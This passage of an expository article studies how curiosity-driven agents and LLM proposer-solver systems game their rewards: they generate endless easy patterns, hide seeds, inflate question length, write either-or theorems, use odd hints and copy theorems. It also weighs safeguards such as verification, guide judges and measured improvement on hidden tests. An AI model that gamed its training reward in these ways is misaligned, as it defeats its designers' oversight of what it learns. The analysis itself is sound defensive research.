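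A learning agent won't necessarily find a better plan just because one exists. A robot is unlikely to build a cipher machine by chance and then wait for the first key, which it would have to do before it received any reward. But an agent that can write and run programs needs only a few lines of code to print a long pseudorandom sequence and then its seed.

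## Endless supplies of easy new patterns

An agent can collect compression progress indefinitely, even without a hidden key, from a source whose patterns are always new and quick to learn. It might find such a source, like a shelf of puzzle books that all use the same trick, or build one. Each pattern is a real regularity that the compressor does learn, so the agent gets full credit even under a signed reward.

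### A new rule every hour

Suppose a device shows one bit per second. Every hour it rings a bell, draws a block of 20 random bits, and repeats that block until the next bell. A compressor that hasn't learned the repetition needs 3,600 bits for the hour. If it trains at the end of the hour, it finds the block and stores it in 20 bits, plus 80 bits of instructions for repeating it. The record shrinks to 100 bits and the agent earns 3,500, more than it earned for its discovery about the flickering lamp. The old block doesn't help compress the new one that starts at the next bell.

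The agent's reward over many hours depends on what the compressor learns from the series. One compressor might treat each hour as a separate problem. Another might learn after ten hours that every hour has the same form. It then stores a general rule in 300 bits and only the 20-bit block for each hour. This shortens the ten-hour record from 1,000 bits to 500 and earns the agent a last reward of 500. From then on, the compressor stores the first 20 bits after each bell and predicts the rest. The reward stops because training can't shorten those 20 bits.

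| Hours at the device | Total reward, each rule learned separately | Total reward, family learned after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 35,000 | 35,500 |
| 100 | 350,000 | 35,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,500,000 | 35,500 |

Many practical progress rewards don't count the length of the model, so moving the block into the model's weights counts as a saving. An agent whose compressor already encodes the family can therefore still earn up to 20 bits per hour, compared with 3,600 for an agent whose compressor learns each rule separately.

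Late learning increases the reward here too. If the compressor trained every ten minutes, it would find the block after 600 bits and predict the rest of the hour, and the agent would earn 500 instead of 3,500.

There are about a million possible blocks, enough for 120 years. If the compressor learns the family before then, the agent can alter the device, for example by making the block run backwards on every second repetition. That creates a new family and a new series of rewards, until the compressor also learns how the families vary.

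### The limit for an ideal predictor

A theorem that goes back to Ray Solomonoff limits how much there is to learn from any one source. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, treats a source as a probability distribution μ that some program can compute. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program in bits. The ideal predictor ξ doesn't know which source it faces, so it averages over every candidate ν and gives more weight to those with shorter programs:

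ξ(x) = sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

The true source μ is one of the candidates and no term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). Taking the negative logarithm of both turns probabilities into code lengths:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the number of bits the ideal predictor needs to encode the sequence x. A predictor given the source μ from the start would need −log₂ μ(x) bits. The ideal predictor therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits in total, however long the sequence is.

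Suppose the device draws 20 random bits, repeats them for an hour and then starts again, and a 500-bit program describes it completely. Over a million hours, the ideal predictor would use at most 500 bits more than someone who knew how the device worked. The 20 bits for each new block don't count towards the excess, because nobody can predict them.

This also limits the total reward, which is the code length on arrival minus the final code length. For the ideal predictor, the code length on arrival is on average at most the source's entropy plus 500 bits. No lossless code can have an average final length below the entropy, so the expected total reward is at most 500 bits. Even this bound is loose, since Schaul, Pape and colleagues point out in *Coherence Progress* that a compressor that always finds the shortest program is a fixed procedure and makes no learning progress.

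*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar limit on wrong predictions for a source without randomness. If the device went through its blocks in counting order and its program was still 500 bits long, the probabilities that the ideal predictor assigned to wrong symbols would total less than 347 over an infinite sequence.

Endless reward therefore requires either endless new complexity or a limited learner. An agent that invents a new device every week raises the limit on its total reward by up to the length of each new design. But if a short program produces all the designs, the predictor can learn that program, and the program's length limits the total reward.

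The theorem doesn't apply to real agents. Hutter's version assumes that the predictor's actions don't affect the source, and no computer can run the ideal predictor exactly. In the table above, an agent with a limited compressor earned 3.5 million bits from a 500-bit device, almost all of it because the compressor failed to generalise.

### What progress-seeking agents choose

In *Compression Progress-Based Curiosity Drive for Developmental Learning*, Ngo, Schmidhuber and Ring (2011) let an agent choose which of four functions to study. Each function took two random bits as input. One always returned 1, one copied the first bit, one computed XOR (returning 1 only when the two bits differed), and one returned pseudorandom bits regardless of the input. The agent's reward was the fall in code length, where code length included an estimate of the bits needed to describe the predictor.

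In a typical run, the agent studied the constant function for about 100 steps, then the copying function until about step 1,500. During that time it occasionally tried XOR but made no progress. When its predictor began to improve on XOR, the reward rose suddenly and the agent switched to that function. It never settled on the pseudorandom function. The agent worked through the learnable functions from easy to hard without a teacher, although it spent about 1,400 steps on copying a single bit.

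The agent had a separate small neural network for each function, so nothing it learned about one could help with another. A pattern device can reward this kind of learner again and again. The number of possible functions grows from 16 with two input bits to more than four billion with five.

Later systems replaced the full history with comparisons between an older and a newer model. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, placed an agent in the middle of a virtual room, where it could turn to watch moving balls. Some stood still, some moved back and forth, some moved at random, and some behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. The reward was the old model's error minus the new model's. After each update, the old model moved slightly towards the new one:

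old model ← 0.9995 × old model + 0.0005 × new model

The agent quickly turned to the lifelike balls, then watched them less as its predictions became accurate. Kim and colleagues scored each method by the inverse of its final prediction error. Their agent scored 7.8 times as high as one that turned at random in a room with several kinds of motion, and 13.8 times as high in a room dominated by random motion. An agent that compared its model with the version just one update earlier scored only 2.2 and 2.5 times as high as the random one in the same two rooms, because the two models were usually too similar to give a useful signal.

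An agent can also exploit an old model that changes slowly. The old model lags roughly 2,000 updates behind the new one, and until it catches up, the agent receives reward every time it looks at a pattern the new model has already learned. A device that changed its rule every 2,000 updates could keep the old model permanently behind.

Hou and colleagues also recorded how their learning-progress reward, which held up well against noise, changes over time. In a simple test with images of digits, it fell to about zero within 150 steps for both predictable and random images. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it shrank as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered an unfamiliar region after about 20 million steps. Hou and colleagues think the jump guides the agent towards high-scoring states, but a device with a new rule could cause the same jump without leading the agent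 to such states.

Their reward measures the change in the logarithm of the error, so halving a tiny error gives the same reward as halving a large one. Once the agent can predict the rest of the scene, learning to predict a small blinking pattern in one corner could be as rewarding as learning to predict a whole new room.

In these experiments, progress-seeking agents left a source once they had learned it. But the sources followed fixed rules, so the results don't show whether an agent would leave one that kept producing new patterns.

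### Agents that make their own novelty

Agents rewarded for prediction error, rather than compression progress, have created their own sources of reward. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested an agent that received this kind of bonus while it searched mazes for a goal. Its standard set of actions included firing a weapon. The agent learned to stand and fire until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways that were hard to predict.

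The habit was worse when the maze held no goal. The agent rewarded for prediction error scored 72 on a measure of how much ground it covered, while an agent with no bonus scored 191. Removing the weapon raised the first agent's score only to 87. Savinov and colleagues suspect that it then stayed close to the walls, where a small movement changes the view most.

An agent rewarded for progress should stop firing once its predictor no longer improves. It would have less reason to stop if every shot produced a new pattern that the predictor could learn.

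The paper's own method rewards an observation only if the agent would need more than a set number of steps to reach it from the places it remembers. A picture of a new bullet mark is one step away from the picture before it, so it gets no reward. This agent scored 475 in the maze without a goal. The rule should also work against a pattern device next to the agent, since each new screen is one step from the last. But each new page of a book is also one step from the last, so the rule gives an agent little reason to read.

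### When past progress predicts more

To decide whether to stay with a source, an agent must forecast what it will learn there. Schmidhuber and Herrmann, in *Position*, define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". In their longer paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that the chance of further progress falls exponentially after a breakthrough, and they work out how large the next breakthrough is likely to be.

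Suppose an agent looks for ever shorter descriptions of an object by searching through more and more complex models. If the search has gone g bits of model complexity beyond the last breakthrough, the chance of another is roughly 2^(−g). After ten bits without one, the chance is about one in a thousand, though the formula allows for a correction that depends on the object's length.

The expected size of the next breakthrough depends on what kind of world the agent assumes. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the agent has tried models of up to 200 bits. If it assumes the object is a string of random bits, another breakthrough is unlikely and would save only about 2 bits on average. If it assumes a random program produced the object, a breakthrough would shorten the description to about 600 bits on average. If it assumes that objects that are quick to compute are more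 likely, it should expect almost no further progress.

To test this, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. The number of programs ranged from 34 million in one system to 2.3 billion in another, and each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last breakthrough grew.

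The forecast guards against a single hour at the device, because the compressor finds the block and then has nothing more to find. Over many hours it fails, as it does with hidden seeds, if the compressor learns each block separately. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that a long record of progress may be a better guide for sources with structure at many levels. They mention biology, the weather, and artificial examples such as the Mandelbrot set (a fractal) and Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. But an agent would build up a long record with the device too. To tell the device from these sources, the agent has to check whether its discoveries build on one another.

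### Rich structure from short programs

The Game of Life shows why an agent shouldn't avoid every source that runs on a short program. Its rules fit in a few lines, and an observer with unlimited computing power could calculate every future grid from them. With limited computing power, an observer does better to learn which shapes appear, how they move and what happens when they collide. The observer's model can therefore become much longer than the rules that produced the data.

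Epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, captures this difference. It is the length of the best model that runs within the time limit, where the best model minimizes the sum of its own length and the data's expected code length. For a year of output from the pattern device, the best model is the 500-bit description, which leaves 20 bits of randomness per hour, or about 175,000 bits in total. A second year would add another 175,000 bits of randomness but no structure. A reward for new epiplexity would stop once the agent had understood the device, but the Game of Life could keep rewarding it for much longer.

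How much longer is unclear. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. At that minimum rate, doubling the data adds only a constant amount of structure. They note that natural data seem to have much more structure than this guarantees.

Their experiments link higher epiplexity to better performance on tasks outside the training data. But they warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. An agent could learn thousands of useless facts about colliding shapes in the Game of Life.

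### Which self-made patterns are worth having

Mathematicians and composers also produce the patterns they study. Schmidhuber's theory treats their work as a search for compression progress, so a designer who banned self-made data would rule out some of the activities the theory was meant to explain. The designer instead needs a way to distinguish a new theorem from a new block of 20 bits.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider objects most interesting when they shorten the description of what the agent already knows. Objects that contain only a regularity of their own bring quick but local progress. By this test, a theorem that unites two areas of mathematics is more interesting than a new block from the device, which brings only local progress.

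A designer could therefore reward only savings on data that the agent had stored before the new object arrived. The agent would then earn nothing for individual blocks, but would still earn some reward for discovering the general rule, because that shortens the records of earlier hours. However, it would also earn nothing for its first discoveries in an entirely new field, and it would earn full reward for finding a hidden seed, because the seed shortens a stream that it had already stored.

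Another option is to have a judge choose the tasks. OMNI, for example, uses a language model to pick tasks that people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because a machine may not learn from the same things as a person. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could itself learn next.

These are good objections if the goal is to make the agent learn as much as possible. They matter less if the goal is to keep it away from worthless patterns, because worth depends on what people want, not on how quickly a machine improves. A judge trained on human writing at least has evidence about what people want. But it might reject a new kind of mathematics just because it looked unfamiliar.

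### Time charges, falling rewards and outside data

Penalising the agent for the time it spends can discourage difficult discoveries while leaving the device rewarding. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 bits per hour. The device still yields a net reward of 2,500 bits per hour, but a proof that takes 100 hours and saves 50,000 bits now has a net reward of −50,000. The penalty is largest for slow, difficult discoveries, and discounting future rewards has a similar effect. Schaul and colleagues require that a measure of interestingness favour the next easiest pattern. This is sensible for a student with a varied textbook, but for an agent at the device, the next easiest pattern is always the next block.

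It works better to reduce the reward for each new pattern from the same source. If each pattern earned half as much as the one before, the device could never yield more than 7,000 bits in total. But the system has to recognise when two patterns come from the same source, and the agent could build a second device or disguise the first. Halving would also shrink the rewards from rich sources such as the weather, where the 21st discovery would earn less than a millionth of its normal reward.

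Schaul and colleagues propose a measure, coherence progress, that falls as the agent keeps observing the same source, without needing the sources to be labelled. It uses a fixed compressor, such as an ordinary file compressor, to measure how many bits are saved by compressing two parts of the history together instead of separately. This saving is averaged over many ways of dividing the history, and the agent is rewarded for any increase in the average. If the agent keeps observing the same incompressible string of 1,000 bits, the second copy earns a reward of 500, the third 250 and the fourth 125.

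Different hours at the device share only the 80 bits of instructions, so the total reward stays below 80 bits however many blocks the agent collects, provided the fixed compressor can recognise repetition. In a test on Wikipedia articles about animals, using the measure to select articles, starting from "Human", led to "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard", and never to a repeated, empty or scrambled article. The measure's main drawback is that a fixed compressor doesn't learn, so an agent would get no reward for understanding old data better, which is most of what a mathematician does.

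The remaining option is to measure progress on data that someone else has chosen, which would make the device as useless to the agent as a hidden seed. Kim and colleagues start from a reward of this kind, equal to the drop in the agent's error on a separate set of validation data. They abandon it because computing the error on such a broad set at every step takes too long, and because nobody can say in advance what the set should contain if the environment is unknown. They use the agent's own history instead, and acknowledge that this comes with no guarantee.

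Outside data would also tie the agent to its designer's interests. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a truly open-ended learner can't depend on people to filter its material. An agent that invented a useful new branch of mathematics might get no reward for it until someone added examples of it to the data.

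## Language models paid to write learnable problems

A language model that writes its own training problems can supply itself with easy new patterns without building any device. In proposer-solver training, one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) tries to solve them. Both usually start as copies of the same model. A round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
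2. The solver attempts each problem several times, often eight.
3. A checker marks each attempt, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof.
4. Training makes the solver's correct answers more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of problems that earned it a high reward.

The method is attractive because a good solver soon outgrows human-written problems. But the proposer controls the data that its own reward depends on.

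### Solve rate as a stand-in for learning

The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under most existing reinforcement-learning methods, a language model learns nothing from a question it always or never answers correctly. Many of these methods compare the score of each attempt with the average score on the same question. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, each score equals the average and the model doesn't change. A useful problem therefore has a solve rate above 0 and below 1.

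Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the formulas that several systems use. In Absolute Zero, which trains on coding problems without any human-written examples, the proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds. R-Zero, which also starts without human examples, favours problems that the solver gets right half the time:

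reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 1/2| − penalty for repeated questions

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

These rewards measure how well the solver does now, not how much it has improved. The proposer can therefore earn reward for problems that are hard but teach nothing, as in the noisy TV problem. Suppose each problem is to determine whether the last bit of an encrypted number is 0 or 1. The solver can't do the calculation, so it guesses and is right half the time. With eight guesses per problem, the proposer earns about 0.73 on average under R-Zero's formula and about 0.5 under Absolute Zero's, and it can generate such problems forever by changing the number.

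Rewarding measured improvement, which is closer to compression progress, would avoid this, because practice at guessing encrypted bits wouldn't improve the solver's results except by luck. But each reward would then require a separate training run. Most systems use the solve rate instead because the solver's attempts already provide it.

### How either-or theorems earned reward

In short runs, the two kinds of reward can look alike, because moderately difficult problems are often useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) and found that the two differed. Their solver had to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Most were competition or textbook problems, and the team had removed those that earlier models could prove easily.

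The solver and proposer both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every target statement. For each target the solver had not yet proved, the proposer read the statement and wrote a simpler, related theorem, which the solver also attempted eight times. The solver then trained on its correct proofs of theorems it had proved in at most half of its attempts.

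A third copy of the model, the guide, judged the quality of each new theorem. The proposer's reward was

reward = (1 − solve rate) × guide score

The first factor became zero if the solver never proved the theorem, or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 percent of the batch. The guide score came from three ratings:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The whole guide score is zero if complexity is 3 or 4 or if the total is negative. For example, a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 0 and no redundancy scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, before rescaling within the batch.

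Bailey and colleagues also ran the system without the guide, so that the reward depended only on the solve rate. After about 4 million generated proofs, the proposer began to produce many more theorems that the solver could train on. Over 80 percent of its theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10 percent of the targets. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the target set. The extra theorems did not help the solver prove more targets.

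The logical form of such theorems may explain why they earn reward, although Bailey and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. To prove "A or B or C or D", the solver needs to prove only one of the four claims. Suppose A is routine and the other three are false. On its own, A would have a solve rate of 1 and earn the proposer nothing. If the solver picks one of the four claims at random, it succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and the proposer earns 0.75. The solver practises finding the routine claim in a list, which is little use for proving a theorem with a single difficult conclusion.

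An either-or conclusion also makes the proposer less likely to write a false theorem. A false theorem has a solve rate of zero and earns no reward, but adding one provable alternative to its conclusion makes the whole theorem provable. This would explain why the number of usable theorems rose while their value fell.

### What the guide changed

With the guide, either-or conclusions stayed about as common as in the target set, and conclusions were about as long as those in the set. This is partly because Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions during a long trial run, in which they looked for flaws in the generated theorems and told the guide to mark them down. Under the final instructions, the guide gives conclusions with several unrelated alternatives a complexity score of 3 or 4, which removes the entire reward.

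The better test is how many targets the solver proved. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and projected the share of targets the solver would eventually prove at least once. The projection for the full system was 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The full system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets the solver never proved with reinforcement learning alone.

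After 6.3 million generated proofs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly a hundred times its size, did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it had been training on these targets and had used about 1,900 attempts per target, including its attempts at the proposer's theorems. The result shows how far long practice on a fixed set of problems can take a small model, but doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics.

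The guide accounts for only part of the gain. The projected share was 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it, and repeated fits to random halves of the data had a standard deviation of 1.1. The solver did better with the guide throughout training, so the small benefit is probably real. Even the proposer that wrote mostly either-or theorems helped the solver more than reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

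Showing the proposer the unsolved targets made a larger difference. Another run without the guide rewarded the proposer on solve rate alone and gave it a general request for a non-trivial theorem instead of the unsolved targets. The proposer learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without a proposer.

The proposer can also stop earning rewards when the solver becomes too predictable. Bailey and colleagues tried a different training method for the solver, and its answers quickly lost their variety. The solver then proved most theorems either every time or never, so almost nothing the proposer wrote earned a reward. The proposer stopped learning, and the solver did no better than it did when trained by the same method without a proposer.

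### Longer questions in R-Zero

R-Zero has no proof checker or answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its solve rate is therefore the share of attempts that give that answer. When Yu and colleagues reran the system, a measure of how varied the word pairs in its questions were fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became extremely long. Longer texts contain more different word pairs, so the rise doesn't show that the questions covered a wider range of material.

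Making a question longer can also bring its solve rate close to the value that gets the highest reward. If a solver gets a routine step right 93 percent of the time, it will complete ten such steps without an error in about 48 percent of attempts. The proposer can then combine ten easy exercises into one question and get a reward of 0.97 out of 1. Yu and colleagues found that the questions became harder, measured by how often a fixed model got them wrong, but they attribute this mainly to length rather than deeper reasoning.

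Their remedy, R-Few, shows the proposer zero to five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600, which is 1 or 5 percent of a large public collection. The solver trains on human and generated questions with mid-range solve rates. With these changes, the length and variety of the questions stayed stable.

| System, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base | Average score on nine benchmarks |
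|---|---|
| No further training | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent of human examples | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent of human examples | 56.7 |

Some of the improvement may come from the solver's practice on human questions, since R-Few changed the solver's training as well as the proposer's. The proposer's reward may also have changed. The published formula is the same as R-Zero's, but the text below it describes an additional term for similarity to the human examples. If the formula is right, examples in the prompt were enough to keep the proposer from inflating its questions, even though inflating them would still have earned reward.

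### Strange hints in G-Zero

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to tasks without a correct answer, such as writing an email or giving advice. The proposer writes a request and a hint. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

The proposer gets a larger reward when the hint makes the solver's original answer less likely. The reward is the average fall in the log-probability of each token, a word or part of a word, in that answer. A reward of 0.05 means that the hint makes each token about 5 percent less likely on average. Huang and colleagues reason that the reward will be large only if the request is difficult and the hint supplies something the solver was missing.

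Huang and colleagues expected the proposer to look for shortcuts, so they added two penalties to its reward. The first subtracts 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200. The second subtracts the fraction of the batch with similarly worded requests, so a pair whose request resembles a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. These penalties are large compared with the rewards. In the first round, the pairs kept for training had average rewards of 0.04 to 0.06 before penalties, depending on the type of task, and a 400-character hint would lose 0.06. Huang and colleagues report no run without the penalties, so it isn't known how much gaming the penalties prevented.

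The penalties do not prevent a simpler shortcut. A short hint such as "answer in French" would make an English answer far less likely without improving it. Before the solver trains, the system discards the half of the pairs with the largest shifts. This protects the solver from many such hints, but the proposer still receives its reward for them.

Over two rounds, with one run per model, the average score rose from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In a trial third round with the Llama model, the solver's answers became so short that the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the solver's training method, which favours shorter answers, and partly to the proposer, which they think produced increasingly odd hints that shifted the probabilities without giving useful guidance. In Qwen's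 second round, the average shift increased, which they interpret as the proposer finding harder requests for a stronger solver. Odd hints could produce the same increase, so a rising reward is weak evidence of progress.

### Rewarding measured improvement

*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) describes a teacher that chooses practice tasks for a learner and earns a reward based on the learner's relative improvement. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reward to a language model that writes the problems itself.

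Their teacher and student both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The team collected competition mathematics problems that this model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and kept half of them for the final test. The teacher never sees these problems. Its reward is calculated as follows:

1. The teacher writes a set of 64 questions with answers.
2. A copy of the student trains on the set for ten steps.
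3. The copy and the untrained student both attempt 64 of the hard problems.
4. The teacher earns the copy's accuracy minus the untrained student's accuracy.
5. The system discards the copy and starts the next trial from the same student.

This is a signed progress reward on problems that the teacher didn't write. Because the system discards each copy of the student, the teacher can't gain by making the student worse and then better. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the best copy becomes the new starting student, and the teacher has to improve on that one.

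Sundaram and colleagues compared this teacher with one rewarded for moderately difficult questions. They measured variety with a score that roughly counts the different ideas in a set of 128 questions.

| Source of the questions | Variety score |
|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.9 |
| Teachers rewarded for improvement | 32.0 and 34.7 |
| Teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty | 10.8 |

One of the three teachers rewarded for difficulty also wrote questions that improved students' performance little or not at all on any of the three sets of hard problems. Students of the teachers rewarded for improvement progressed at similar rates. Rewarding measured improvement reduced the gaming in this experiment.

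It also helped students solve more problems. After training directly on the hard problems from MATH, a standard collection, a student solved 9.6 percent of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the questions that had earned the student its promotions raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Correct answers evidently mattered less than what the questions asked about, since only about a third of these questions came with a fully correct answer, compared with 55 percent of those from the teachers rewarded for difficulty.

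The evidence comes from one small model and at most 200 rounds of teacher training, so it doesn't show whether the teacher would learn to game the reward in a longer run. The measurement is also coarse, since one extra correct answer out of 64 changes the accuracy by 0.016, more than the average gain needed to promote a student. To reduce the effect of luck, the team trained several students on each set and averaged the results, which added to an already large amount of computation.

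### Estimating improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to predict how much a problem would help without training on it. The method uses gradients, which show how a small change in each of the solver's weights would alter its error. It computes one gradient for the new problem, g, and another for a set of reference problems, r. For a small training step of size η, the fall in error on the reference problems is approximately

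improvement ≈ η × (g · r)

The dot product g · r is large when both gradients are large and point the same way, so a proposer rewarded with it could increase its reward just by writing problems with large gradients. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which depends only on their directions and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

In a coding experiment, the reference was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The solver's average accuracy was 58.4 percent on coding tests and 50.4 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Each figure is an average of three runs. The coding result is more reliable because the mathematics result varied by nearly 3 points between runs.

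The same reward failed in a different way on the 3,323 Lean targets. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The proposer learned to copy the theorem, and 96 percent of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of it by round 75. In an earlier round, 77.5 percent differed from the original only in names and spacing. With a difficulty reward, near-copies fell below 1 percent.

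A renamed theorem has almost the same gradient as the original, so the cosine between the two is close to 1. Training on the renamed theorem may barely improve the solver, because it already has a proof. The dot product could reveal this, since gradients shrink as the error on a problem approaches zero. The cosine ignores gradient size, which prevents the proposer from exploiting large gradients but also hides how little is left to learn. If the proposer had been rewarded for measured improvement on unseen problems, it would have gained little by copying.

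The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the share of symbols and words the two statements have in common. A copy with a cosine of 0.95 and 90 percent overlap then earns 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and 30 percent overlap earns 0.21. Near-copies fell below 0.5 percent after round 60. After 93 rounds, the solver matched the difficulty reward's result at round 150, with 40 percent less computing time. By round 150, however, it had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward, a small lead from one run of each method. The novelty factor also compares only wording, so restating the same theorem in different notation could still earn reward.

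*CompassPlay* also tested a version of Sundaram and colleagues' method. It took 109 hours of graphics-processor time for 20 rounds, compared with 95 hours for 200 rounds of gradient matching, and the solver's coding accuracy ended below where it had started. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is weak evidence of how well the original works, but it does illustrate how much computation the method needs. Each round required 16 short training runs, which produced at most four different rewards for 256 problems because every problem in a set received the same reward.

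### What each safeguard leaves open

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Training on wrong answers | Correctly solved problems that are not worth solving |
| Showing the proposer real problems | Drift towards unrelated topics | Copies and needlessly complicated variants |
| A judge of quality | Flaws that its instructions describe | Flaws that nobody foresaw, and the judge's own mistakes |
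| Diversity terms | Repeated wording | New wording with nothing new to learn |
| A frozen proposer | Learning to exploit the reward | Running out of useful problems |
| Measured improvement on real problems | Problems that don't help the solver | High cost, luck, and neglect of skills outside the test |

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much formal verification can contribute. A proposer writes specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, and a solver writes programs with proofs that they meet those specifications. The formal verifier accepts a program only if it meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary software tests try only a few inputs, so a faulty program can pass. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its programs, including unverified ones, its success rate on first attempts fell from 65.6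 to 31.8 percent on one benchmark and from 25.3 to 11.3 percent on another.

But the verifier doesn't check whether a specification is worth meeting. If a specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list is correct. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also easy to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. The solver's proofs of either-or theorems in the work by Bailey and colleagues were all valid too. Verification keeps errors out of the solver's training, but the proposer can still earn reward for problems from which the solver learns nothing.

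Real problems do more to keep the proposer's problems relevant, but the proposer can copy a real problem if it sees one that also determines its reward. The experiment by Sundaram and colleagues prevents this by hiding the real problems from the proposer and counting only the solver's results on them. Measuring on a hidden test set also protects against other exploits.

A judge can identify pointless problems before the solver wastes effort on them. However, the proposer trains against the judge throughout the run, and Bailey and colleagues kept their judge fixed. They expect harder targets to require a judge that learns which theorems help. Such a judge could be trained to give high scores to theorems that the solver practised shortly before proving their targets. Its scores would then be closer to a measure of improvement, though a theorem could get credit for a proof the solver would have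 found anyway.

Diversity terms take little compute, but those in use compare wording. R-Zero penalized repeated questions, but its questions still lost their variety and then grew much longer. A proposer could satisfy any such penalty by changing the names and numbers in one easy exercise, much as a pattern device can show a new block every hour.

A frozen proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, because it isn't trained. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a frozen proposer helped the solver more than having none, but less than a trained proposer did, even when the trained one had no guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems that the frozen proposer tended to write, so fewer of the new ones were useful. Yu and colleagues similarly found that R-Few's average mathematics score fell from 71.0 to 68.0 when its proposer was left untrained. However, *A Deep Dive into Scaling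 RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which training both the teacher and the student worked little better than training only the student.

Even without a reward to exploit, a model may write poor problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that a teacher model asked to combine problems into harder ones tends to produce easy paraphrases. The method therefore discards any combined problem that the weakest student solves too often.

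Wilf and colleagues keep the proposer's weights fixed, but in every round they show it a fresh selection of earlier problems, labelled by how often the current solver succeeds. This lets the proposer adapt to the solver without being trained to maximise a reward. When they used a fixed selection instead, the average score fell by 10.6 percent, mainly because the proposer repeated itself more. The labels gave only rough control over difficulty. The solver succeeded in 55 percent of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 percent of attempts at problems meant to be hard.

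## Measuring progress on a fixed, hidden test set

An agent gets no reward for decoding a private encrypted stream if the designer measures progress on a hidden test set, which the agent can neither choose nor see. Mittal and Gupta call such data a sealed audit, and they worked out the conditions under which an agent can't farm a signed compression-progress reward measured on it.

### The conditions

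Let E be the model's average code length per item over a fixed distribution of test items. As before, signed rewards telescope to the starting value of E minus the final value. The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- The test distribution stays the same, and the agent can't choose or alter it.
- The reward is signed.
- The agent's possible models form a class of limited capacity.

The limit on capacity matters because the designer can't measure E exactly. A real test contains a finite sample of items, and a model may do better on that sample than on the whole distribution. The more varied the possible models, the more likely one of them is to fit the sample by luck.

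### The bound for a finite test

Let Δ be the largest gap between measured and true code length for any model in the class. Mittal and Gupta prove that

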